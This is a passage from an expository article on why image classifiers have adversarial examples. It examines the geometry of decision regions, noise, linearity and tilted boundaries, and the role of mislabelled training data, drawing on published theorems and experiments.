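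Two real photographs of the same class usually needed one such correction, and the corrected midpoint looked almost identical to the original. Paths to the altered revolver needed several rounds of correction. Vrabel and colleagues found a path for every pair they tried, and the loss along each path stayed below about 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence above about 99.9%. They checked several hundred points on each piece of a path, so they could have missed a very thin barrier.

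They also compared 5,000 straight lines between two real photographs with 5,000 between a real photograph and an adversarial one. At the point on each line where the network's confidence in the shared label was lowest, the median confidence was about 17% for pairs of real photographs but only 0.25% for pairs that included an adversarial one. Adversarial examples look isolated along a straight line, even though a winding path connected them to the main region for their label in the cases the researchers followed up.

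Connected label regions rule out one kind of isolation but allow another. Suppose a network labels some pictures of revolvers "golf ball". If the "golf ball" region is connected, these pictures can't form a pocket surrounded only by correctly labelled revolvers, which is the puzzling kind of isolation. But a path through the region to a real golf ball eventually reaches pictures that do show a golf ball, where the label is correct. Correct answers could therefore still surround the errors, with "revolver" on most sides and "golf ball" at the far end. Whether they do is hard to determine, because many of the pictures in between show neither object clearly and have no correct label.

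Vrabel and colleagues suggest that regions with the same output are likely to connect because the input space has so many dimensions. They imagine dividing the space into small cubes, each labelled with the network's approximate output there. In three dimensions a cube shares a face with 6 others, but in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture it shares a face with 6,144. If labels were assigned at random and only 1% of cubes had a particular one, each cube would still have about 61 neighbours with that label, and a connected network of such cubes would almost certainly run through the space. They offer this as a conjecture about untrained networks and acknowledge that outputs in neighbouring cubes are far from independent. The argument may also explain why true islands are more plausible in scene-parameter space, where there are only three coordinates and so few ways for regions to connect.

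### Why noise misses errors that are close

Random noise can miss nearby errors even when they aren't in pockets at all. Suppose a picture lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary and everything beyond the boundary is an error. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many coordinates the picture has. The noise therefore causes an error with probability

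P(error) = 1 − Φ(d/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

If the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, d/s must be 2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33s away. A standard ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so a typical noise vector has a length of s√150,528, or about 388s. This is 167 times the distance to the nearest error, yet the network still classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An optimiser can reach an error with a much smaller change because it moves directly towards the boundary.

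The distance to the boundary grows slowly as errors in noise become rarer. At one error in a million, it is 4.75s, only about twice the distance at one error in a hundred. The error set in this example is half of the entire space, so it is not an isolated pocket.

The same calculation can be applied to the MNIST contrast, where an optimised change of 0.06 on each of 784 pixels has a length of 0.06 × 28, or 1.68. A single flat boundary at that distance would cause errors on about 5% of digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the noise in the 2013 study caused errors on 49%. Part of the difference must come from the nine wrong classes, each with its own boundary, and from digits that lay closer than average to a boundary. Small pockets would have made errors under noise rarer than the flat boundary predicts, so they don't explain the difference.

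The figure of 2.33s depends on the boundary being flat. If the errors were instead the longest 1% of the noise vectors, the error rate would be the same, but the errors would form a shell around the picture about 390s away. A typical noisy copy would still have to move only about 1.6s to become an error. A theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that, among all error sets with a given probability, a half-space has the greatest average distance from the noisy copies. This geometry is a good reason to agree with Ford and colleagues that nearby errors are a natural consequence of ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures.

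Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call a classifier's resistance to large random changes "apparent stability". They find it paradoxical that a classifier can have this resistance and still make errors very close to most of its inputs. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each picture where an adversarial change fooled the network, they measured the length of that change and then tried 2,000 random changes at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length. Even at 10 times the length, most random changes did not alter the label.

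A flat boundary would produce the same result. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change 10 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it less than once in 50 million attempts. The change would have to be about 24 times as long as that distance to cross 1% of the time. The occasional successes in the experiment are more frequent than a flat boundary would produce, so either the boundary curves towards those pictures or the attack missed a closer error. Sutton and colleagues also added noise to the training pictures, which greatly reduced accuracy and did little to remove the adversarial examples.

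They analyse a simple model in which the data of each class fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier separates the classes with a plane halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely if ε is small, so one might expect many errors. But in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points are about ε from the decision boundary, on the correct side. If the data are spread evenly in each ball, then for δ > ε

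- the classifier is wrong with probability at most ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2);
- no change of length δ or less can fool it with probability at most ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2);
- a random change from the ball of radius δ fools it with probability at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the classifier gets at most about 2 points in a million wrong. A well-chosen change of length 0.1 makes it misclassify all but about 2 points in a million, while a random change of the same length does so at most 3 times in 100,000. Tests with small random changes would therefore make the classifier look almost perfect.

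The third bound goes to zero as the dimension increases only if the total length of the random change stays fixed. Sutton and colleagues point out that noise with a fixed standard deviation per pixel gets longer as the number of pixels grows. For such noise, the flat-boundary calculation gives an error rate that doesn't depend on the dimension.

### How close must the errors be?

These models place the boundary near the data from the start. Gilmer and colleagues asked how far away a network could possibly keep its errors, given only how many it makes. Suppose it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere. They used a known geometric inequality to show that the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when all the errors form a single cap around one pole. A single coordinate of a random point on a sphere in n dimensions is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap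 must therefore begin at a height of about z/√n above the equator, where Φ(z) = 1 − μ, and nearly all points lie close to the equator. The average distance is then at most roughly

z/√n

for any network whatsoever. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10, on a sphere of radius 1.

This cap is an isolated region on the sphere, since correctly classified points surround it completely. This arrangement keeps the errors as far from other points as possible, yet in high dimensions most points are still close to the cap. A cap covering 1% of a sphere is a small spot at the pole in three dimensions, but in 500 dimensions it reaches almost to the equator.

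The ReLU network that had made no mistakes on 20 million random points had errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula would limit the average distance to about 0.23, so the network was not far from the best possible. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever errors were common enough to count, the average distance was close to the maximum, even though the largest networks had eight layers and 29 million parameters and the simplest had a single hidden layer. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors after enough training.

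Real pictures aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and for them the error rate alone implies much less about how close the errors are. MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and little in most others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error set by placing all the errors far out in the direction of greatest variation. It contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from the average digit. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, about a fifth of the distance that the geometry of the digits would have allowed.

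### Does the theory fit larger pictures?

The sphere is an example of concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions in which most of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small. Several theorems based on this property imply that adversarial examples are inevitable, assuming that each class of pictures is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, each reduced to several sizes.

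They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of coordinates. The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, whereas it would approach zero as n grew if each class filled a fixed share of the image space. Each class therefore occupies a share that shrinks at least exponentially with n. When they put these values into one of the theorems, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so the theorem gave no guarantee.

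The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed and made the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. But for changes as small as the ones they studied, the theorem requires λ to be below about 0.0003, and more photographs seem very unlikely to lower it that far.

The researchers still found adversarial examples. They trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, on pictures from 64 to 400 pixels square. For each network, they found the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. From the smallest pictures to the largest, this error fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, even for the most robust network at each size.

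"Easier to fool" here means a smaller change per pixel. A picture 400 pixels square has 39 times as many pixels as one 64 pixels square, and the total length of the change grew from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds. But distances between whole pictures grow by a factor of about 6 over this range, so the errors moved closer relative to those distances.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also looked for changes that led to one particular wrong label. For seeds at the largest size, these changes were about 1.5 times as long as the easiest change, averaged over the possible labels, down from nearly twice as long at the smallest size. Even the hardest label to reach took a change only about 1.8 times as long at the largest size. The regions of all 15 seed labels therefore pass close to most of the pictures, which fits large, sprawling regions better than scattered pockets.

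They leave open whether the trend with picture size comes from high-dimensional geometry, the pictures or the networks. Geometry alone doesn't make the trend inevitable. A network trained on pictures 64 pixels square could process pictures 256 pixels square if each block of 4 by 4 pixels were first averaged into one. The most efficient way to fool it would be to change all 16 pixels in a block equally, which takes the same change per pixel as before. The network would therefore be no easier to fool on the larger pictures, though it would also be no more accurate. Networks trained directly on larger pictures probably became easier to fool because of what they learned from the additional detail.

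## Do they come from too much nonlinearity or too little?

Researchers have given two opposite explanations for adversarial examples. One is that networks are too nonlinear, so their scores can change steeply enough for a misclassified input to sit next to a correctly classified one. The other is that networks are too close to linear, so thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. Both explanations concern errors close to correctly classified inputs, and they may not explain an error that such inputs enclose. Building an enclosed error by hand shows how much nonlinearity is needed to produce one.

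### An isolated error built by hand

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every input. Three ReLU units can form a narrow hump:

h(x) = relu(x − 0.50) − 2 relu(x − 0.51) + relu(x − 0.52)

where relu(z) = max(0, z). The function is zero up to 0.50, climbs to 0.01 at 0.51, falls back to zero at 0.52 and stays there. Now let the network answer "yes" whenever the score

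1 − 200h(x)

is above zero. The score is 1 almost everywhere, but it dips to −1 at 0.51 and is negative between 0.505 and 0.515. The network gets 99% of the inputs right and is wrong in one short interval with correct answers on both sides. The dip is a glitch of magnitude 100, the largest possible for a function with a Lipschitz constant of 200.

If the network has a second input y and the score ignores it, the error is no longer isolated. The network is then wrong for every y as long as x is in the bad interval, so the errors form a strip from one edge of the square to the other. With three inputs they form a slab. One way to close off the strip is to add a hump in the y direction and combine the two humps in a second layer:

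1 − 200 relu(h(x) + h(y) − 0.01)

Neither hump alone can exceed 0.01, so the outer unit responds only where the two overlap. The errors now fill a diamond around (0.51, 0.51), 0.01 wide from corner to corner. The same construction works for n inputs with 3n + 1 units, and the errors take up 0.01ⁿ/n! of the input space. About one random test point in 20,000 would land among them with two inputs, and about one in 6 million with three.

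The second layer keeps the score flat outside the hump. He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, prove that with two or more inputs, a ReLU network needs at least two hidden layers to represent finite-element functions, which engineers build from local humps like this one. With only one hidden layer, each unit creases the function along a line that crosses the whole input space, and the other units cannot end the crease partway.

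An enclosed error doesn't need flat surroundings, though, and one hidden layer of three units is enough to make one:

relu(x − 0.5) + relu(y − 0.5) + relu(1 − x − y) − 0.005

This score is negative inside a tiny hexagon around (0.5, 0.5) and positive outside it, rising with distance from the hexagon. Networks this small can't have many such regions. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) prove in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* that, for all but exceptional choices of the parameters, each decision region of a ReLU network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 units has at most one bounded piece.

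These constructions show that a ReLU network needs only a few units to contain an isolated error, but not that training ever produces one.

### Narrow networks can't have islands

It takes at least three straight lines to enclose a finite piece of a plane, and at least n + 1 flat walls to enclose a finite region in n dimensions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) extends this idea to networks of any depth. If no layer has more units than the network has inputs, then every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. The theorem covers ReLU networks and networks with any continuous, strictly increasing activation, such as the sigmoid. In a network this narrow, a patch with the wrong label therefore reaches the edge of any box around the data.

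The theorem applies to some of the networks that gave rise to the pocket hypothesis. The digit classifiers in which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples had 784 inputs and no hidden layer wider than 456 sigmoid units. None of these networks can have a pocket of wrong labels surrounded only by inputs with the correct label. Yet optimised changes to the inputs fooled them on every digit, so pockets can't explain those errors. The theorem doesn't cover AlexNet, whose first layer has more outputs (about 290,000) than inputs (150,528).

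Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, reach a stronger conclusion under stricter conditions. They prove that each label's region is a single connected piece if

- no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, counting the inputs as the first layer;
- the weight matrices have full rank, as almost all matrices do;
- the activation is continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any value.

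Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, meets the last condition. The proof starts at the last hidden layer, where the points that give one class the highest score form a convex, and therefore connected, set. Tracing a connected set back through any of these layers gives another connected set.

The proof fails for ordinary ReLU because ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero. Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, in which one label's region has two separate pieces. Both pieces extend to infinity, as the theorem of Beise and colleagues requires, so the network has no islands.

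A narrow network can still make errors, because it may have to join regions that should be separate. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this with rotated copies of a single handwritten 1. One class contained copies rotated by up to 5° in either direction, and the other contained copies rotated by 15° to 20° in either direction. A leaky-ReLU network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units learned 2,000 examples of each class without a mistake. The nearly upright digits lie between the strongly rotated ones that lean left and those that lean right, but under the theorem, the network must connect the left-leaning and right-leaning groups.

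The researchers found a path from a digit leaning one way, through an adversarial version of a nearly upright digit, to a digit leaning the other way. They checked 10,000 points on each half of the path, and the network confidently labelled all of them as strongly rotated, although the pictures in between looked nearly upright. They conclude that a simpler classifier is not a defence against adversarial examples, because a network has to be complex enough to keep separate regions apart.

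The theorem guarantees a connection somewhere in input space, but not necessarily near ordinary digits. Limited width also doesn't fully explain such connections, because Vrabel and colleagues found the paths between photographs described above using GoogLeNet, which is too wide for either theorem to apply.

### Does steepness cause the errors?

Szegedy and colleagues tried to trace AlexNet's instability to the steepness of its layers. A ReLU layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. The layer can't stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of ‖W‖, the most that W stretches any vector, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying these factors across all the layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product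 is the bound of about 790,000 given earlier.

A small product would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist within a certain distance, but Szegedy and colleagues emphasise that a large one doesn't prove that any exist. The product can greatly overstate the steepness. Suppose one layer multiplies a first coordinate by 10 and a second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged. The real Lipschitz constant reaches the product only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers stretched most.

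Even the exact constant would not settle the question. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes them 1,000 times steeper without changing any of its classifications, so steepness matters only relative to the margin between classes.

Steepness limits how small an isolated region can be. The hand-built error can be so narrow only because its score has a slope of 200, but something else has to make the score reverse direction. Steepness also doesn't explain why networks with different training data share many of their errors, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't address this.

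### Many small changes in a nearly linear function

A year later, Szegedy was one of three researchers who argued that extreme nonlinearity was unnecessary. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Change every input number by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and with n inputs and weights of average size m the total increase is

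ε × m × n

When each pixel of a 784-pixel digit changes by 0.1 and the weights have size 0.05, the score shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92 if every change pushes it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. If the correct class leads by 2, the aligned changes overturn the answer, while a random shift would have to be about 14 times its typical size to do so.

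With 150,528 inputs and the same weights, the aligned changes would shift the score by about 753. That figure exaggerates the effect of dimension, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. But the ratio between the two kinds of shift is √n whatever the size of the weights, which is 28 for the digit and 388 for the photograph.

To apply this to networks, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes a single step, so it works well only if the gradient at the original picture still indicates how to increase the loss some distance away.

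With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a linear classifier for the ten MNIST digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 pictures, an ε of only 0.1 made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15%. A change of 0.25 is about four times the size of the optimised changes from 2013 and is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The maxout network classified about one altered digit in ten correctly, compared with one in a thousand for the linear classifier, which suggests that its nonlinearity does matter over that distance.

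The researchers also took one picture of a 4 and varied ε over a wide range. The class scores changed along noticeably straight segments, and the wrong answers continued for almost any large enough ε. A small pocket of errors would have ended after a short interval in this direction. But the pictures at the largest values of ε no longer show a digit, so they have no correct answer and we can't use them to find where the error set ends.

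Goodfellow and colleagues averaged 12 maxout networks that differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training. The combined network misclassified 91.1% of inputs altered to fool the whole group, and 87.9% of inputs altered to fool just one member. Averaging should have removed most of these errors if they were specific to individual networks, so the networks must have shared many of them, as the networks in the 2013 study did.

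Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that every network resembles the linear classifier one would get from the same data. They tested this by giving the maxout network's adversarial digits to other models. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. Even that is high given nine possible wrong labels, and they think the RBF network has a strong linear component too. But some altered digits may resemble one wrong digit more than the others, which would lead any two reasonable models to agree. If so, the linear explanation is needed mainly to account for the gap between the two percentages.

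Each unit in the RBF network responds strongly only near a certain point, so the network is confident only near those points. It misclassified 55.4% of its adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A highly nonlinear model was thus less confident in its mistakes than a linear one. The researchers also tried deeper models of this kind, but those nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted the training data poorly.

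"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that networks are close to linear because linear behaviour makes training easier, not because the design requires it. The output of a network with a hidden layer can stay flat around each training example and change in between, which a linear classifier's can't. Including adversarial digits in the training data cut a maxout network's error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left the rate between 86% and 91%, presumably because random changes hardly affect the network's score.

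### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of its pieces, so one can count the pieces on the path from a picture to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this path crosses many pieces, and paths in the fast gradient sign direction tend to cross significantly more than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption behind the linear account.

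The number of linear pieces between a picture and its adversarial example rules out a strict version of the linearity account, in which both lie on the same piece. A looser version is still possible, because a function can have hundreds of pieces and still be almost straight if its slope hardly changes from one to the next. Even in a nearly linear network, a path in the adversarial direction should cross more pieces, because a change that shifts the scores a lot probably also shifts the inputs of many hidden units, and each unit that switches on or off starts a new piece. Testing the looser version would require measuring how much the slope changes along the path.

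Iterative attacks give better evidence of nonlinearity. If a network's scores were exactly linear over the allowed distance, one step along the gradient would do as much damage as possible. In practice, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time are more effective. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite this as a weakness of the linear account and a sign that local nonlinearity is important.

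Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the correct class leads by

s(t) = 1 − 2.5t + t²

after a step of length t in some direction. The slope at the start is −2.5, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at t = 0.4. The true boundary is at 0.5, so the estimate is quite good. But the curve then turns round and crosses zero again at t = 2, where the correct answer returns. A one-step attack that overshoots slightly would succeed, and someone who saw only its success might take the network for linear and expect the errors to go on indefinitely. The success of such attacks is therefore evidence about the near edge of an error region, and says little about whether the region has a far edge.

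Curvature measurements also mostly concern the near edge. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues in which the curvature of the decision boundary helped distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. This would be hard to explain if boundaries were flat. The saddle-shaped boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found are further evidence of bending there.

### Tilted boundaries

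Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but disagreed with it. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise their argument, linearity alone is not a sufficient explanation, and the tilt of decision boundaries relative to the data is what matters. A tilted boundary passes close to data points in directions in which the data hardly vary.

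A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose one class has x = −1 and the other x = 1, while y stays between −0.05 and 0.05 for both. The boundary x = 0 separates the classes and is 1 away from every point. The tilted boundary x + 10y = 0 also classifies every point correctly, but it is only about 0.1 away from the point (1, 0). The shortest path from that point to the tilted boundary is almost entirely in y, a direction in which the data barely vary. Both boundaries would have the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

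The three linear digit classifiers in the 2013 study support this view. Szegedy and colleagues trained them with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The average change needed to make them misclassify a digit was 0.062 per pixel with the weakest penalty, 0.1 with a stronger one and 0.14 with the strongest. All three classifiers were linear and had 784 inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs can explain why the required change more than doubled. Tilting could explain it. Weights on pixels that hardly vary contribute little to fitting the digits, so the penalty shrinks them and turns the boundary back towards upright. But the error rate on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

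Tilting can't account for every adversarial example. Researchers often picture realistic images as lying on a thin curved sheet in input space, called the data manifold. A tilted boundary produces errors just off that sheet, but Stutz and colleagues, cited by Salvatore and colleagues, also found adversarial examples on it. Tilting alone also produces no isolated regions, because a boundary that tilts away from the data leaves all the inputs beyond it misclassified.

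### Networks that nobody has trained

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks haven't been trained, so neither overfitting nor odd training data can explain the result. An untrained network has no correct answers, so "adversarial example" here means an input very close to the original for which the network's score has the opposite sign.

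The simplest of his results concerns networks with odd activations, for which f(−x) = −f(x). For a fully connected network with an even number d of inputs, whose first layer is random with no preferred direction, and any fixed input x, the probability is at least

1 − 2e^(−τ²/32)

that the score is exactly zero or changes sign within a distance of τ/√(d − 2) times the length of x. With d = 150,528 and τ = 12, a change of about 3% of the input's length is enough with a probability of at least 97%. The proof combines concentration of measure, described above, with the fact that positive and negative scores each take up half of a sphere around the origin.

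Daniely proves a similar theorem for convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, but it probably has little bearing on photographs. Here d is the number of values at each position in the picture. A colour photograph has only three, and with d = 3 the guaranteed distance is longer than the picture's vector. The distance becomes small only when d is large.

The earlier results that Daniely summarises are about fully connected networks. Bartlett and colleagues showed that one step of gradient descent finds an adversarial example, as long as the widths of the layers don't differ exponentially, and Montanari and Wu removed this condition. The success of a single step fits the linear account well. In these networks the boundary lies close to a typical input even before training, so adversarial examples can arise without overfitting or unusual training examples. But these theorems don't establish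 whether the regions on either side of the boundary contain islands, and training may change the shape of those regions completely.

### Regions that extend in nearly every direction

Salvatore and colleagues offer a more recent explanation, based on the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for a CIFAR-10 network, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They calculated the samples' participation ratio, which is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. They conclude that each class fills so much of the image space that every picture is close to every class.

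Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower participation ratios, though the ratio was still about 250 for the most resistant ones. The method may exaggerate the difference. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a small adjustment, the samples keep that variation from their starting points. A high ratio would then mainly mean that the class region passes close to almost any noise image.

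Either reading is evidence against small, scattered pockets as the cause of adversarial examples, but neither supports a nonlinear explanation over a linear one, because a linear classifier's confident region also extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Near-linearity best explains why a single gradient step works and why networks share so many errors. It doesn't explain why repeated steps work better, since that requires curvature. It also doesn't explain why some classifiers are easier to fool than others that are equally linear, but tilting does. Steepness is compatible with nearly all of these findings but predicts few of them.

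### Can a linear function produce an isolated error?

A linear classifier can't produce an enclosed error in input space because each of its regions is convex. Such an error requires some nonlinearity, but not much. A network could be nearly linear around most of its data and still have a hump like the hand-built one somewhere.

In scene-parameter space, a linear classifier can produce an isolated error. For example, suppose each scene is a black picture of 100 by 100 pixels with a single white pixel, whose row and column are the two scene parameters. The correct answer is always "yes". A linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of 1, except for one near the middle, which has a weight of −1, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Black pixels add nothing, so the total is the weight of the white pixel, and the classifier is right at 9,999 positions and wrong at one. On a map of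 positions, correct answers surround this error.

In pixel space, the classifier outputs "no" for every input on one side of a flat boundary, and nothing encloses that region. The two descriptions differ because moving the white pixel by one place is a small step on the map but a large one in pixel space, where one coordinate changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. As the white pixel moves across the picture, the input follows a path with many corners, and that path can cross a flat boundary and come back.

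The car that Inception-v3 missed may be an error of this kind. The neighbouring pictures that it classified correctly were about 0.1 away on each scale, and shifting a nearby car by a tenth of its range changes thousands of pixels. Inception-v3 is far from linear, so the white-pixel example shows only what is possible. Still, because of that possibility, an isolated error on a map of scenes is not evidence of a steep or sharply curved function in pixel space. A few badly set weights could cause such an error, and those weights depend on the training examples.

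## What do the training data and learned features contribute?

Training sets a network's weights, so the causes of its errors must lie partly in the training examples and partly in the features it learned from them. A feature is any number computed from the input, such as a measure of how furry an animal in a photograph is. Most explanations based on training data and features were proposed for adversarial examples, and not all of them apply to isolated regions. An explanation is also much more useful to people who rely on a network if it predicts where the errors are, not just that they exist.

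### Wrong labels in the training set

Suppose someone labels a training photograph of a frog "ship" by mistake, and the network trains until it fits every example. The network then misclassifies that photograph and, because its scores change continuously, every picture close enough to it. If the other frog photographs nearby are labeled correctly, the result is an isolated region of misclassification whose cause and position are known.

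Large networks often fit wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argue that it is much less benign for inputs close to the test pictures. They found wrong labels even in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they proved a theorem about what such labels do. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains inputs of only one class, and that each holds at least c₂/k of the data. Someone then flips each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

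(k / (η c₂)) × ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error within 2ρ of at least a share c₁ of the data.

In the proof, each training example has probability at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball and having a wrong label. With this many examples, the chance that a given ball contains no wrong label is at most δ/k, so the chance that at least one of the k balls contains none is at most δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in the ball has an error within that distance. If ten balls hold a tenth of the data each and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 6,900 examples are enough for every ball to contain a wrong label with 99% probability.

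The theorem gives the position of the errors but not their size. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a classifier could be wrong at the mislabelled training points and nowhere else. (A network with continuous scores can't quite do this, but its error regions could be tiny.)

In an experiment with neural networks, the researchers made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the copies varied a lot, the network fitted the wrong labels. Over a range of flip rates, it still made almost no mistakes on new copies, but its error rate under attack rose sharply. When the copies varied little, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and attacks rarely succeeded. This is good evidence that the network became vulnerable because it fitted the wrong labels, not merely because the data contained them.

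Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the activations of the network's last hidden layer, where most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. Closeness in this plot is only limited evidence of closeness in input space, because the final layer is linear and pictures that receive the same answer tend to end up on the same side of the plot anyway.

### Are wrong labels enough?

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption that each ball contains a single class. Their theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of inputs have a misclassified point within distance ρ, but the number of training examples it requires grows with the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the data. For MNIST digits and changes of 0.2 per pixel, they roughly estimate that the theorem requires 10^784 examples, although experiments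 with 50,000 digits already show the effect.

They also prove that no theorem covering all classifiers could close this gap. On a high-dimensional sphere, random training points lie so far apart that a classifier can fit each wrong label within a small region around that point, leaving hardly any other input close to such a region. Networks are far more vulnerable than such a classifier, so they must fit wrong labels in a way that leaves more inputs close to an error.

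Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with data that lie along a line in a plane. Each mislabelled point is at the base of a T-shaped region of errors. The stem is very thin where it meets the line, so the classifier gets almost all the data right. The head of the T is wide and lies just above the line, so a small upward change moves many correctly classified points into it. Testing only points on the line would reveal a tiny isolated error and miss most of the region.

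Real labelling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people labelled each picture and the majority label was wrong about 9% of the time. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same rate of random mistakes made a network clearly less robust. The pictures that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, in the sense that a network did much worse on them if they were missing from its training set.

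This is a serious objection to the claim that wrong labels cause adversarial examples in general, and Sanyal and colleagues themselves conclude that removing wrong labels would not be enough. It is a weaker objection to the claim that wrong labels cause isolated regions. Isolated regions are hard to find because few test pictures come near them, and a wrong label on an unusual picture should produce an error of this kind.

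The harm a wrong label does also depends on how the network fits it. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, among linear models that fit noisy data exactly, the one with the smallest weights is vulnerable to adversarial changes even if the true function is not. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained on adversarial examples can fit wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible error under moderate attacks.

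An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues is consistent with the second result. They gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training digits, or about 9,000. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every label, while one trained on adversarial examples failed to fit 997, 994 of them randomly assigned. The second network must still have fitted several thousand wrong labels, although the researchers emphasise the ones it ignored.

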